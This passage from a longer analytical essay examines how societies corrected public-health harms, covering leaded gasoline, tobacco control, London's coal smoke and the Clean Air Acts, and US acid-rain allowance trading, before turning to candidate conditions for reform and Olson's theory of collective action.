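The United States finished phasing out leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Elsewhere, the makers of lead additives kept resisting. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a study of New Zealand, describes how one manufacturer, Octel, ran newspaper advertisements linking high-octane unleaded fuel to cancer, on the grounds that it would produce more benzene in exhaust. The advertisements left out the fact that leaded gasoline also contained suspected carcinogens, which refiners added to stop lead building up in the engine. New Zealand's energy minister began to waver in late 1994.

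By 2021 every country had ended the sale of leaded gasoline for road vehicles. People still encounter lead in old paint, electronic waste and water pipes. Glavinskas and Galst count 9.2 million lead service lines in the United States. Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded gasoline, partly because some of their engines need higher octane than ordinary unleaded fuel provides.

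## Smoking: half a century of reform against an organised industry

General Motors turned against leaded gasoline once lead threatened its catalytic converters. Cigarette makers had no comparable reason to accept reform, because almost any measure that worked would reduce their sales. They formed a *concentrated opposition*, meaning a few organisations that each stood to lose a great deal. Even so, the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to preliminary government figures cited in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). Smoking is therefore a good test of the claim in premise 3 that reform worked because the opposition was weak or scattered.

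### The campaign to keep the science unsettled

Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1953 American researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. That December, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public-relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he convinced them that it would be better to support science than to shun it. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which funded research and publicised scientists who doubted the link.

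The companies could lose the scientific argument and still benefit, as long as the public thought it was unsettled. If experts seemed to disagree, smokers had a reason to put off quitting and politicians had a reason to put off legislation. Kehoe had defended leaded gasoline with a similar demand for proof, but his industry paid for nearly all the research on lead. Independent scientists had already produced strong evidence against cigarettes, so the tobacco companies concentrated on what people believed about it.

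US Surgeon General Leroy Burney said in 1957 that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* reports that in 1959 he called smoking a principal factor in the rise of the disease. Congress passed no law on the subject until 1965. The historian Allan Brandt told NPR in 2014 that by 1964 there was very little controversy among scientists outside the industry, but many ordinary people still believed there was because of what he called an "invented controversy".

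The campaign was one of several causes of delay. Brandt says President Kennedy was reluctant to confront the industry because he needed Democrats from tobacco-growing states to support civil rights. Some doctors also thought smoking was a private matter between them and their patients.

The companies later used other methods to head off regulation. They promoted voluntary codes on marketing and labelling that they knew were ineffective, according to a 1989 planning document described in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. They also ran programmes that supposedly discouraged young people from smoking. *Harmful Marketing* describes one that the industry introduced in states considering limits on marketing to young people. The companies claimed it would help parents, but used it to persuade politicians that new rules were unnecessary. Researchers began publishing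 studies of the industry's internal papers only in 1995, four decades after the campaign began.

### The measures and their effects

Burney's successor, Luther Terry, appointed a panel to review the evidence. He let the tobacco companies veto any proposed member without giving a reason, and chose five smokers and five non-smokers, none of whom had taken a public position. The panel still concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies' veto made it harder for them to call the panel biased.

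Terry released the report on a Saturday, 11 January 1964, to get it into the Sunday newspapers without disturbing the stock market. The economist Kenneth Warner estimated in 1977 that events like this each cut cigarette consumption per person by 4–5% for a year or so, but that consumption in 1975 would have been 20–30% higher without the cumulative effect of publicity and policy since 1964.

**Package warnings.** A 1965 US law required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also stopped states from requiring stronger warnings, which suited the companies. Nobody has isolated a large effect from this label. Later warnings in other countries, with photographs covering much of the pack, are probably more effective.

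**Broadcast advertising.** In 1967 federal regulators ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give free time to anti-smoking messages. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. The companies offered in 1969 to withdraw from broadcasting, and Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971. Consumption rose by about 4% over the next three years. One likely reason is that stations without cigarette commercials no longer had to run the free anti-smoking messages. The figures suggest that the messages worked better than the ban, but they don't prove it, because other influences on smoking also changed in those years.

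**Taxes.** Economists measure how strongly buyers react to price with the *price elasticity of demand*:

price elasticity = percentage change in quantity bought ÷ percentage change in price

Studies in rich countries usually find that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts sales by about 4%. Suppose a pack costs $8, including $3 of tax, and a state where people buy 100 million packs a year raises the tax by 80 cents. If shops pass on the full increase, the price rises by 10% and sales fall to about 96 million packs. Tax revenue rises from $300 million to about $365 million, so the state treasury gains from a measure that the industry opposes. Roughly half of such a fall in sales usually comes from people quitting or never starting, and the rest from smokers who cut down. Smuggling and shopping across state lines reduce the tax's effect.

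Governments first justified smoke-free laws as protection for people around smokers, but the laws also change how much smokers smoke. *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) pooled 26 studies. Where workplaces banned smoking completely, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who continued smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Some of this difference may be because workplaces with fewer smokers can adopt a ban more easily.

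**Litigation.** For decades, smokers who sued tobacco companies nearly always lost, because juries accepted that the smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. Employers had once used the same argument to avoid paying injured workers. The tobacco companies told juries that everyone knew about the danger while telling the public that it was unproven. In the mid-1990s, state governments began suing to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' defence worked poorly against the states, because they had not chosen to take the risk.

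In 1998 the four largest companies, which had already settled with four states, settled with the other 46. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and close the research council that had grown out of the 1954 committee. To cover the cost, they raised prices by about 45 cents on a pack that then sold for a little over $2. At a price elasticity of −0.4, an increase of about a fifth would cut sales by about 8%, so the settlement worked much like a tax. But the payments also gave the states a financial interest in continued cigarette sales, and most states spent little of the money helping people quit.

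The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. It commits member countries to measures such as advertising bans, smoke-free public places and higher taxes. The United States signed but never ratified it. Between 2007 and 2020, 136 countries adopted at least one of the measures that WHO recommends. According to a projection cited in the online handbook Tobacco in Australia, these measures result in about 81 million fewer smokers and more than 28 million fewer early deaths, though many of the prevented deaths are still in the future.

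*Smoking-related deaths averted due to policy progress* (Levy, 2013) projected that policies adopted by 41 countries between 2007 and 2010 would prevent 7.4 million deaths, including 3.5 million through taxes, 2.5 million through smoke-free laws and 0.7 million through warnings. These figures give an idea of which measures matter most, but they depend on how many countries adopted each measure as well as how well it works. They also come from a simulation, SimSmoke, whose assumed effects rest on earlier studies and expert judgement, so the ranking is not independent evidence for those effects.

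### Eight million deaths avoided

Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths*, estimated the combined effect of everything done in the United States since 1964. Their method had three steps:

1. They reconstructed how people born in each year since 1864 had actually smoked, using national health surveys that began in 1965.
2. They estimated how the same people would have smoked if tobacco control had never existed. This was their counterfactual.
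3. They applied the death rates of current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked to both histories, and compared the number of deaths.

Holford and Levy, in *Supplemental Information About the Models*, explain the first step in detail. The surveys asked people when they had started and stopped smoking. Because smokers die earlier, old people who live long enough to answer a survey are less likely to have smoked than their generation as a whole, and the researchers corrected for this. For each generation at each age, they then calculated

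share who smoke = share who ever started × share of those who have not quit

Suppose that 70% of a group of men have started smoking by the age of 30. If 2% of the remaining smokers quit each year, 38% of the group still smoke at 60. If 5% quit each year, only 15% do. Now suppose that, at 60, smoking adds 10 deaths a year per thousand current smokers and 3 per thousand former smokers. Among 10,000 such men, smoking then causes about 48 deaths a year at the slower quitting rate and about 32 at the faster one, so faster quitting avoids about 16 deaths that year. Holford and colleagues made this kind of comparison for every generation and year, with separate figures for men and women.

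They had to decide what would have happened without tobacco control. The share of men who had taken up smoking by 30 was already falling before 1964, so they could not simply assume that habits would have stayed the same. They used one main scenario and two others as upper and lower limits. Holford and colleagues reported these results for 1964–2012:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths avoided | 5.3 million | 2.7 million |
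| Years of life saved | 111 million | 46 million |
| Rise in life expectancy at age 40 | 7.8 years | 5.4 years |
| Part of that rise associated with tobacco control | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |

In total, tobacco control prevented 8.0 million early deaths, or between 7.4 and 8.3 million under the other two scenarios. The people who avoided an early death gained an average of 19.6 years each. Tobacco control accounted for about 30% of the increase in American life expectancy at age 40, which NPR misreported as a 30% increase in life expectancy itself.

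Smoking still killed about 17.7 million Americans over the same period. Without tobacco control the total would have been 25.7 million, so reform prevented 31% of the deaths. That share rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% in 2004–12, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*. Most people who died of smoking in the late 1960s had already smoked for decades when the report came out. A man who died at 60 in 2008 was about 16 in 1964, so he could have never started.

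The count leaves out deaths from second-hand smoke. Warner, who also worked on the study, said in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) that the total would probably be about 10 million if the estimate were extended to 2014 and included those deaths.

### How much credit belongs to policy

One weakness of the counterfactual is that it attributes every departure from the projected trend to tobacco control. Holford and Levy state that the model does not explicitly represent any policy. It includes the rates at which people started and stopped smoking, but no variable for a tax or an advertising ban. If better education or changing fashions had led Americans to smoke less after 1964, the method would count that as an effect of tobacco control too. The range of 7.4 to 8.3 million doesn't address this problem, because it comes from varying the projected trend, not from considering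 other causes.

The paper says only that tobacco control was "associated with" the avoided deaths. Its co-author David Levy went further in Medical Xpress (2014), attributing the fall in smoking to the 1964 report and the activity that followed it. That claim is easier to defend under Warner's definition of tobacco control, which includes private and voluntary efforts to help people quit or stop them starting, as well as government measures. Because this definition covers even a doctor's advice or a charity's leaflet, the 8 million avoided deaths are a poor measure of what laws achieved.

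Another model produces a much lower estimate of tobacco control's contribution to life expectancy. In *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012) attribute 9% of men's gain since 1960 and 14% of women's to tobacco control, compared with 30% and 29% in Holford and colleagues' study. The two studies start in different years, and Holford and colleagues measured life expectancy only from age 40, when smoking begins to kill in large numbers. Those differences may explain part of the gap, but it is wide enough to show how much the estimate depends on the model.

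The estimate could also be too low. Some people had been quitting since the early 1950s because of news about lung cancer, and a counterfactual based on smoking before 1964 includes that early effect in the normal trend.

Comparisons between countries give some independent evidence that policy reduced smoking. Scientific American's *Anti-Tobacco Efforts Have Saved Millions of Lives Worldwide* reports that smoking fell from 26% to 18% between 1990 and 2012 in New Zealand, which joined the WHO convention early and banned smoking in almost all workplaces in 2004. In Russia, which passed its anti-tobacco laws only in 2013, the smoking rate among men had stayed at about half for three decades. Countries where people are already turning against smoking may find such laws easier to pass, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause. But education and fashion alone seem unlikely to explain such a large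 difference between the two countries.

Even if a third of the avoided deaths would have been avoided anyway, reform saved more than 5 million lives. That is enough to reject the strict form of the claim about opposition, although the industry probably delayed the correction. The American smoking rate did not fall to half its 1965 level until about 2005, some 55 years after Doll and Hill's first study. Nobody knows how much shorter the lag would have been without the industry's campaign, because nicotine is addictive and many smokers would have struggled to quit regardless.

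### Smoking today and the dispute over vaping

The American cigarette smoking rate fell to 9.9% in 2024, its first time below 10%. More than 24 million adults still smoke, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says smoking kills nearly 500,000 people a year. Many of those who die started smoking when it was far more common. The American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%* reports that 18.8% of adults used at least one tobacco product, including e-cigarettes, in 2024.

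WHO (2025) counts 1.2 billion tobacco users worldwide in 2024, about one adult in five, down from 1.38 billion in 2000. The number of users has fallen by 120 million since 2010, or about 9%. WHO describes this as a 27% drop "in relative terms", which presumably refers to the fall in the share of adults who use tobacco. According to UN News (2025), over half of the global decline came from WHO's South-East Asia region, where use among men fell from 70% in 2000 to 37% in 2024.

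As with road deaths, the rate and the number can move in opposite directions. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of the world's men who smoked fell from 41% to 31%, and the share of women from 10.6% to 6.2%. Because the population grew, the number of smokers still rose, from 721 million to 967 million.

E-cigarettes have divided people who otherwise agree about smoking. Most health researchers consider them much less harmful than cigarettes, and British officials have promoted them to smokers as a substitute, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). A smoker who switches completely probably benefits a lot. The WHO is more worried about people who would never have smoked. Etienne Krug, one of its directors, says e-cigarettes are "hooking kids on nicotine earlier" and could undermine decades of progress.

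Recent American figures fit the more hopeful view better. Holford and colleagues warned in 2014 that e-cigarettes and similar products might cancel some of the health gains if people used them alongside cigarettes. Since then, adult smoking has roughly halved. About 7% of adults now vape, according to Fortune (2026), and teenage vaping is at its lowest in more than ten years. IBTimes UK's *Trump White House Reportedly Ordered Release of Detained Chinese Vapes* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as 5.2% of middle and high school students, or about 1.4 million. These trends do not show that vaping caused the fall in smoking, which began decades before vaping did. The effects of vaping for forty years are also unknown, because nobody has vaped that long.

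### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

Britain has adopted a measure that would eventually end legal cigarette sales. The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026 (UK government, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old that person becomes. The Act also bans vape advertising and lets ministers restrict packaging and flavour branding that appeal to children. New Zealand passed a similar generational ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it before it took effect.

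Rigley's *Last generation of smokers* reports that the British government expects the number of smokers to fall from 5.5 million in 2023 to about 0.7 million in 2056. The government also expects the law to prevent 154,800 deaths in England by 2100, only about twice the 80,000 that smoking now causes in the United Kingdom each year. The ban does nothing directly for people who already smoke legally, and most of those it protects would not have died of smoking until the second half of the century.

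American policy has moved the other way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise new nicotine products before companies can legally sell them. In May 2026 the agency announced that it would generally not prioritise action against some unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while their applications were pending. Some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the policy only the night before, two of them told the Associated Press. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that the policy could bring hundreds more products to market. Health groups, paediatricians and parents sued the FDA over it in July (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA Over Policy*, 2026).

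The industry has also kept its political influence. Tobacco interests gave $6 million in 2025 to President Trump's inauguration and a political fund that supports him, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations*. Reynolds American gave the fund another $5 million a week before the FDA's announcement. The timing does not prove the money bought the policy. The White House says its decisions rest only on science, and that recent evidence shows vapes and pouches can help adults quit smoking.

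The federal government has lost much of its capacity to reduce smoking. In January 2026, the American Lung Association described the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health as effectively dismantled, according to Tobacco Reporter's *American Lung Association Releases Tobacco Control Report* (2026). The association said the office's advertising campaign, in which former smokers describe their illnesses, would end that year. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids credits those advertisements with helping more than a million people quit.

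Congress still funds the office, which has a budget of $246 million, but its permanent staff are on paid leave and forbidden to work, according to a staff union quoted in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The union says the office's programmes are on hold or run by contractors. The health department replies that the CDC continues to meet its critical responsibilities. The office also used to coordinate the regular federal reports on adult smoking, which have appeared irregularly since the cuts. If smoking starts to rise again, surveys could detect it within a year or two, but most of the resulting deaths would come decades later.

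## Urban air pollution: from the London smog to acid rain trading

Smoking kills too slowly to produce a single disaster that forces politicians to act, but coal smoke produced one in the London smog of December 1952. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act about three and a half years later. The smog doesn't explain the whole correction, because campaigners had worked out much of the remedy before 1952 and smoke levels were still falling long after news coverage of the disaster ended. The United States passed its law against acid rain in 1990 without any comparable disaster.

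### Smoke laws before 1952

Mosley, in *Clearing the air*, reports that by 1900 bronchitis was the most common cause of death in England, killing between 50,000 and 70,000 people a year. Doctors, engineers and lawyers had been founding anti-smoke societies since the 1840s, and Parliament had passed several smoke laws, with little effect. Manufacturers only had to use the "best practicable means" of reducing smoke, which in practice meant whatever equipment they thought they could afford. Fines were too small to deter them. Farran, in *The Great London Smog of 1952*, adds that London officials brought few prosecutions because they had to prove that the smoke was black, which was difficult.

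The laws also exempted private homes, which produced more than half of the smoke in city air. Politicians were reluctant to interfere with the coal fire because people loved it. George Orwell defended it in 1945, calling a gas or electric fire "a dreary thing by comparison". Coal was also cheaper, and a 1946 report on domestic fuel found that heating a room continuously with it cost about half as much as with gas or electricity. Before 1945 most families rented their homes, and few landlords would pay to replace a working fireplace.

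Scattered opposition made it harder to reduce smoke in British cities, although it is an advantage for reformers according to premise 3 of the argument from precedent. American states could sue a handful of tobacco companies, but most of the smoke in British cities came from millions of householders, who breathed it themselves and also voted.

### The Beaver Committee

The government was slow to respond to the smog. The health minister, Iain Macleod, complained that "anyone would think fog had only started in London since I became Minister". In January 1953 the housing minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that he was not convinced more legislation was needed. Under pressure from newspapers, doctors and MPs, the government appointed a committee of inquiry that July, led by the industrialist Hugh Beaver. Macmillan was still sceptical in November, when he wrote in a memorandum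 that "we cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy" and recommended popular short-term measures such as masks.

The committee examined the damage that smoke did every year, not only during the five days of smog. Its final report, in 1954, said that bronchitis killed 107.9 of every 100,000 people in England in 1951, compared with 5.5 in Norway, 5.0 in Sweden and 2.2 in Denmark. Smoke probably does not explain the whole gap, since doctors in different countries may have certified the same illness differently. The figures were for the year before the smog, so anyone could have made the comparison without it. The committee put the economic damage from smoke at £250 million a year. It saw little justification for controlling factory smoke unless the government also dealt with household chimneys, and it hoped to cut smoke by perhaps 80% within ten to fifteen years.

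Its main proposal was smokeless zones, areas where nobody may emit smoke, which the barrister Charles Gandy had already suggested in 1936. The smog mainly drew attention to such ideas. The London County Council's medical officer later wrote that it "took a catastrophe" to focus public attention on how seriously smoke affected health. Even then, the government acted only after Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP, had introduced his own bill based on the committee's proposals. He withdrew it in return for a somewhat weaker government bill, which became the Clean Air Act in July 1956. *The Impact of British Domestic Air Pollution Legislation* notes that the Act came seven years before comparable American legislation but was arguably at least a century late.

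### The Clean Air Act of 1956

The Act banned dark smoke from chimneys and set maximum fines of £10 for private homes and £100 for other buildings. Firms could argue that the smoke was unavoidable, and they had up to seven years to alter their equipment.

The more important part of the Act let local councils create *smoke control areas*, where any smoke from a building was illegal. Inspectors could enforce this without instruments, by looking for smoke coming from chimneys. Residents could switch to gas, electricity or a low-smoke solid fuel such as coke.

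Many older grates could not burn these fuels, so the Act provided grants to convert them. Central government paid 40% of the cost, the council paid 30%, and the owner or occupier paid the rest. The Beaver Committee had expected a conversion to cost £10, of which the household would pay £3. By 1970 the average cost was £70 and the household's share was £21.

The Act did not cover sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas that also comes from burning coal, because officials thought it was impossible to eliminate. In a larger compromise, the Act allowed councils to create smoke control areas but did not require them to. In 1959 the government asked about 325 councils in the most polluted districts to draw up plans. By 1970 only twelve had fully carried them out. Coke was a by-product of making gas from coal, so it ran short as natural gas from the North Sea replaced coal gas. In mining towns, where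 employers paid miners partly in coal, many people resented a ban on burning it.

Smoke at one site in Salford, near Manchester, averaged 520 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) in the year to March 1956 and 507 in the year to March 1962, according to Hansard (1963), the record of Parliament. In December 1962 another smog settled over many British cities and caused about 700 excess deaths in London. *The Times* condemned the "atmosphere of lethargy" since the Act. Public attention to the 1952 disaster had lasted long enough to produce a law but faded before it could make councils use it. A second Clean Air Act, in 1968, required councils in the worst areas to submit plans. Smoke control covered all of London by 1980 and all of Greater Manchester by 1990.

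### How much of the fall was due to the Act

In 1956, London's smoke was about thirty times the level that WHO considers safe, and by 1990 it had fallen to just above the recommended level, according to *The UK Clean Air Act, black smoke, and infant mortality* (Fukushima, 2021). The Greater London Authority's *1952 air quality in a modern context* (2022) attributes the improvement from the mid-1960s to cleaner fuels such as gas, the closure and relocation of power stations, and the decline of heavy industry. If these changes fully explain the improvement, the Clean Air Act deserves little credit for it.

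Fukushima tried to isolate the effect of smoke control areas in 58 English towns and cities outside London between 1957 and 1973. Places that adopted them were already more polluted and poorer, so simply comparing them with places that didn't would be misleading. Fukushima therefore also compared seasons. People burned much more coal for heating in winter, so a ban on household smoke should reduce winter smoke far more than summer smoke, whereas a factory closure would tend to reduce both. Suppose winter smoke falls by 100 µg/m³ and summer smoke by 30 in a town with smoke control, and by 60 and 20 in a town without it. Winter smoke falls by 70 more than summer smoke in the first town and by 40 more in the second, so the estimated effect of smoke control on winter smoke is a reduction of 30 µg/m³.

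By this method, smoke control areas accounted for 18% of the total fall in smoke, or about 36 µg/m³ of an average fall of about 200 µg/m³. This probably underestimates what the Act achieved, because it leaves out the ban on dark smoke elsewhere and counts each area only from the day its order took effect, although many residents had already converted their grates. The policy was also still incomplete in 1973, when smoke control areas covered only about 35% of the land in these places.

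In *The long-term human capital and health impacts of a pollution reduction programme*, Fukushima, von Hinke and Sørensen (2024) compared monitoring stations inside and outside smoke control areas. An order reduced smoke inside its area by nearly 20 µg/m³, about 18% of the average level. This matches the earlier 18% only by coincidence, because that figure was a share of the total fall over sixteen years. Smoke also fell at stations outside the areas, so other changes were cleaning the air too. The orders had no clear effect on sulphur dioxide, which is unsurprising because coal and solid smokeless fuels release similar amounts of it.

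Gas is a weak rival explanation for the early years, because North Sea production began only in 1967. Only about 17% of urban households had central heating in 1966. By 1970 a quarter of all homes had it, but half of those systems still burned coal.

The Act also helped gas spread, because from 1964 its grants covered gas and electric appliances. The National Centre for Atmospheric Science describes the Clean Air Acts as an incentive to convert, first to smokeless fuels and later to North Sea gas. Suppose a family used a grant to switch to gas in 1966 but would otherwise have switched in 1974. The Act prevented eight winters of that family's smoke, but later winters would have been free of it anyway. Because the law and the change of fuel overlapped, no single percentage can divide the credit between them.

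The fall in smoke probably saved many lives in winters without a smog. Fukushima estimates that each 1 µg/m³ reduction in smoke prevented 0.04 infant deaths per 1,000 births. The full reduction of 200 µg/m³ would then have prevented 8 deaths per 1,000, in places where the infant death rate was 28 per 1,000 in 1957. That would explain as much as 70% of the fall in infant deaths over the period. This share seems high, since medical care was also improving, but infant deaths did fall in the same season as the smoke. Fukushima and colleagues also found that babies conceived after an order took effect were about 60 grams heavier at birth and nearly a centimetre taller as adults.

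### The American market in sulphur dioxide

American policy on acid rain targeted sulphur dioxide, which the British Act had left out. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces acid rain largely to an earlier reform. To meet local air-quality standards in the 1970s, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys. These carried the gas away from nearby towns, but it formed acid in the atmosphere and fell tens or hundreds of miles downwind. By the late 1980s many people feared that acid rain was damaging forests and lakes.

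Congress responded in 1990 with a *cap-and-trade* system. It capped total emissions and gave power plants free *allowances*, each a permit to emit one ton. Plants could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, but those that emitted more than their allowances covered had to buy more or pay a fine of $2,000 a ton. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000 the system covered about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Continuous monitoring, which would have been impossible for millions of British fireplaces, made cheating difficult, and nearly every plant complied.

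Trading cuts costs for the same reason it did with lead in gasoline. Suppose plants A and B each emit 20,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year and each receive allowances for 10,000. Plant A can cut its emissions for $150 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B needs a scrubber, which removes the gas from its exhaust, at $450 a ton.

| | Cut at A (tons) | Cut at B (tons) | Total cut (tons) | Total cost |
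|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | $6.0 million |
| With trading | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | $4.5 million |

With trading, A cuts an extra 5,000 tons and sells 5,000 allowances to B. At $300 per allowance, both plants are $750,000 better off.

Power-plant emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Emissions could legally exceed the cap in 2004 because plants had saved allowances from earlier years. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Studies estimate that trading cost between 15% and 90% less than conventional rules would have, depending on which rules they compare it with. Costs were also well below the forecasts made before the program began.

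Part of the saving came from an unrelated reform, the deregulation of railways. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own freight rates, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants then fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants would have switched to this coal without any acid rain law, and emissions from the units the program later covered were already falling between 1985 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to rail deregulation and two-thirds to the program. The program's flexibility still mattered, because a rule requiring every plant to install a scrubber might have kept companies from using the cheaper coal instead.

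### Why most of the benefit was in health

Congress wanted to protect forests and lakes, but sulphur dioxide also forms sulphate particles in the air. Many are less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), small enough to get deep into the lungs. Evidence that such particles harm people grew rapidly in the decade after the law passed. Schmalensee and Stavins give these later estimates of the program's yearly benefits:

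| Benefit | Billions of 2000 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 50–100 |
| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Better visibility | 4–6 |
| Ecosystems | 0.5 |

They say health accounts for more than 95% of the benefits, although their figures imply 92% to 94%. The program cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, so even the lowest estimate of the health benefits is about 26 times the highest cost. The health estimates depend on the value economists put on an avoided death, but even if that value were ten times too high, the health benefits would still exceed the cost.

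Lakes recovered much more slowly than the air. A federal assessment in 2005 found that reversing acidification takes far longer than scientists had expected. One reason is that acid rain washes calcium and other acid-neutralising minerals out of the soil, and weathering rock replaces them slowly. The benefits to ecosystems alone were probably smaller than the cost of the program, though at least one study estimates that they were larger.

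Premise 3 also assumes that people could measure the harm they were correcting. Here Congress acted on a harm it knew about and, largely by luck, reduced a much greater one that researchers had not yet measured well.

### The collapse of the allowance market

By the late 1990s it was clear that deeper cuts would be worthwhile, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to lower the cap. President George W. Bush proposed a much lower cap in 2002, but his bill died in committee in 2005. EPA then tried to get a similar result through a rule. Plants in the eastern states it covered would have to give up three allowances, instead of one, for each ton they emitted.

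Companies could save existing allowances for use under the new rule, so the price rose, passing $1,200 in 2005. Hurricanes and breakdowns on the coal railways also pushed it up. Several states and electricity companies sued, and in July 2008 a federal appeals court struck the rule down. Under the Clean Air Act, each state must stop its pollution from interfering with another state's air quality, and unlimited trading between states could not ensure that. The allowance price fell from $315 to $115 on the day of the ruling. A replacement rule in 2011 restricted trading so much that allowances sold for 56 cents at EPA's 2012 auction.

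Despite the collapse, emissions in 2010 were only about a third of their 1990 level, and states still had to reduce them by other means, such as installing scrubbers or closing coal plants. But further reductions were likely to cost more, because companies had less freedom to make cuts where they were cheapest.

### Urban air today

Road traffic is now the main source of air pollution in London. Farran cites official estimates that polluted air causes between 28,000 and 36,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. For London in 2019, one estimate is about 4,000 deaths, while the London Museum's *The Great Smog of 1952* gives roughly 6,000. The lower figure matches the count for the 1952 smog, but comparing them is misleading because the 1952 count covers only two weeks rather than a whole year, and coal smoke also killed people during the rest of the 1950s.

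Traffic fumes are much harder to see than coal smoke, and they rarely appear on a death certificate. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old Londoner, died after an asthma attack in 2013, and a second inquest recorded air pollution as the cause of her death. This made her an identifiable victim of a harm that usually has none. A bill to establish a right to clean air, known as Ella's Law, passed the House of Lords in December 2022 but stalled in the Commons.

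London began charging drivers of the most polluting vehicles in 2019 and extended the charge to the whole of Greater London in 2023. Researchers at Imperial College London found that introducing the charge made very little difference to levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the main pollutants in exhaust. The mayor calls the scheme a success because only 5% of cars in London were liable for the charge by October 2023. As with the switch from coal fires to gas, we can't tell from that figure how many owners would have replaced their old vehicles anyway.

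In many poorer countries, the air is still as dirty as it was in British cities in the age of coal. Fukushima finds that smoke levels in the English towns between 1957 and 1973 were comparable to the fine-particle level in Kanpur, India, in 2016, the highest yearly average in WHO's 2018 database. Household smoke and coal are major sources of pollution in these countries, as they were in Britain before smoke control.

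## Which conditions made correction possible

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that reform worked because people could measure the outcome and identify victims, and because the opposition was weak or scattered. The five histories do not fit this premise well. Cigarette makers were rich and organised, nobody could name most of the victims of coal smoke, and millions of householders slowed smoke control because they were attached to their coal fires. Other features of the cases may better explain why reform succeeded.

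### Seven candidate conditions

- *Measurable outcome*: a quantity that rises and falls with the harm, and that people outside the responsible industry can measure repeatedly by the same method. Road deaths and lead in blood are examples.
- *Identifiable victim*: someone whom others can name as harmed by a particular cause, such as a miner killed by a roof fall.
- *Scattered opposition*: resistance from many people or firms that each stand to lose fairly little, the opposite of concentrated opposition.
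- *Control point*: a small set of firms, sites or products through which a government can regulate the harm.
- *Affordable substitute*: another way to get most of what the harmful product or practice provided, at a price that those who have to pay will accept.
- *Triggering event*: a sudden event that pushes a slow harm to the top of the political agenda.
- *Independent corrector*: a court, agency, electorate, union or research body that can act against the harm because the harm has not weakened it.

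A condition is *necessary* if no correction happens without it, and *helpful* if it only makes correction faster or more likely. If even one harm was corrected without a condition, that condition is not necessary.

### Why a few companies organise better than a million people

The idea that scattered opponents are easier to beat comes mainly from the economist Mancur Olson. In 1965 he disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to promote it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who doesn't pay for lobbying gets the same higher price as one who does, and his dues would hardly affect the result, so he has little reason to pay.

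Suppose a safety rule would cost four companies $25 million each and save a million people $100 each, so that total costs and benefits are equal. A $5 million lobbying campaign would defeat the rule. Any one of the companies could pay for the whole campaign and still save $20 million. None of the million people would spend $5 million to save $100, and a $5 donation from one of them would make almost no difference, so they may never organise.

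Large groups can discourage free riding with *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer their members journals and insurance. Some workers therefore had organisations that could bargain over safety, while people who breathed lead or smoke had no similar organisation.

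Taken literally, Olson's theory is too strong as a description of politics. It implies that self-interested people in a large group will contribute nothing without coercion or a similar device, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom says became known as the "zero contribution thesis". But women and Black Americans have built much larger movements than small groups have, partly because a movement needs only a committed minority, which a large population is more likely to contain.

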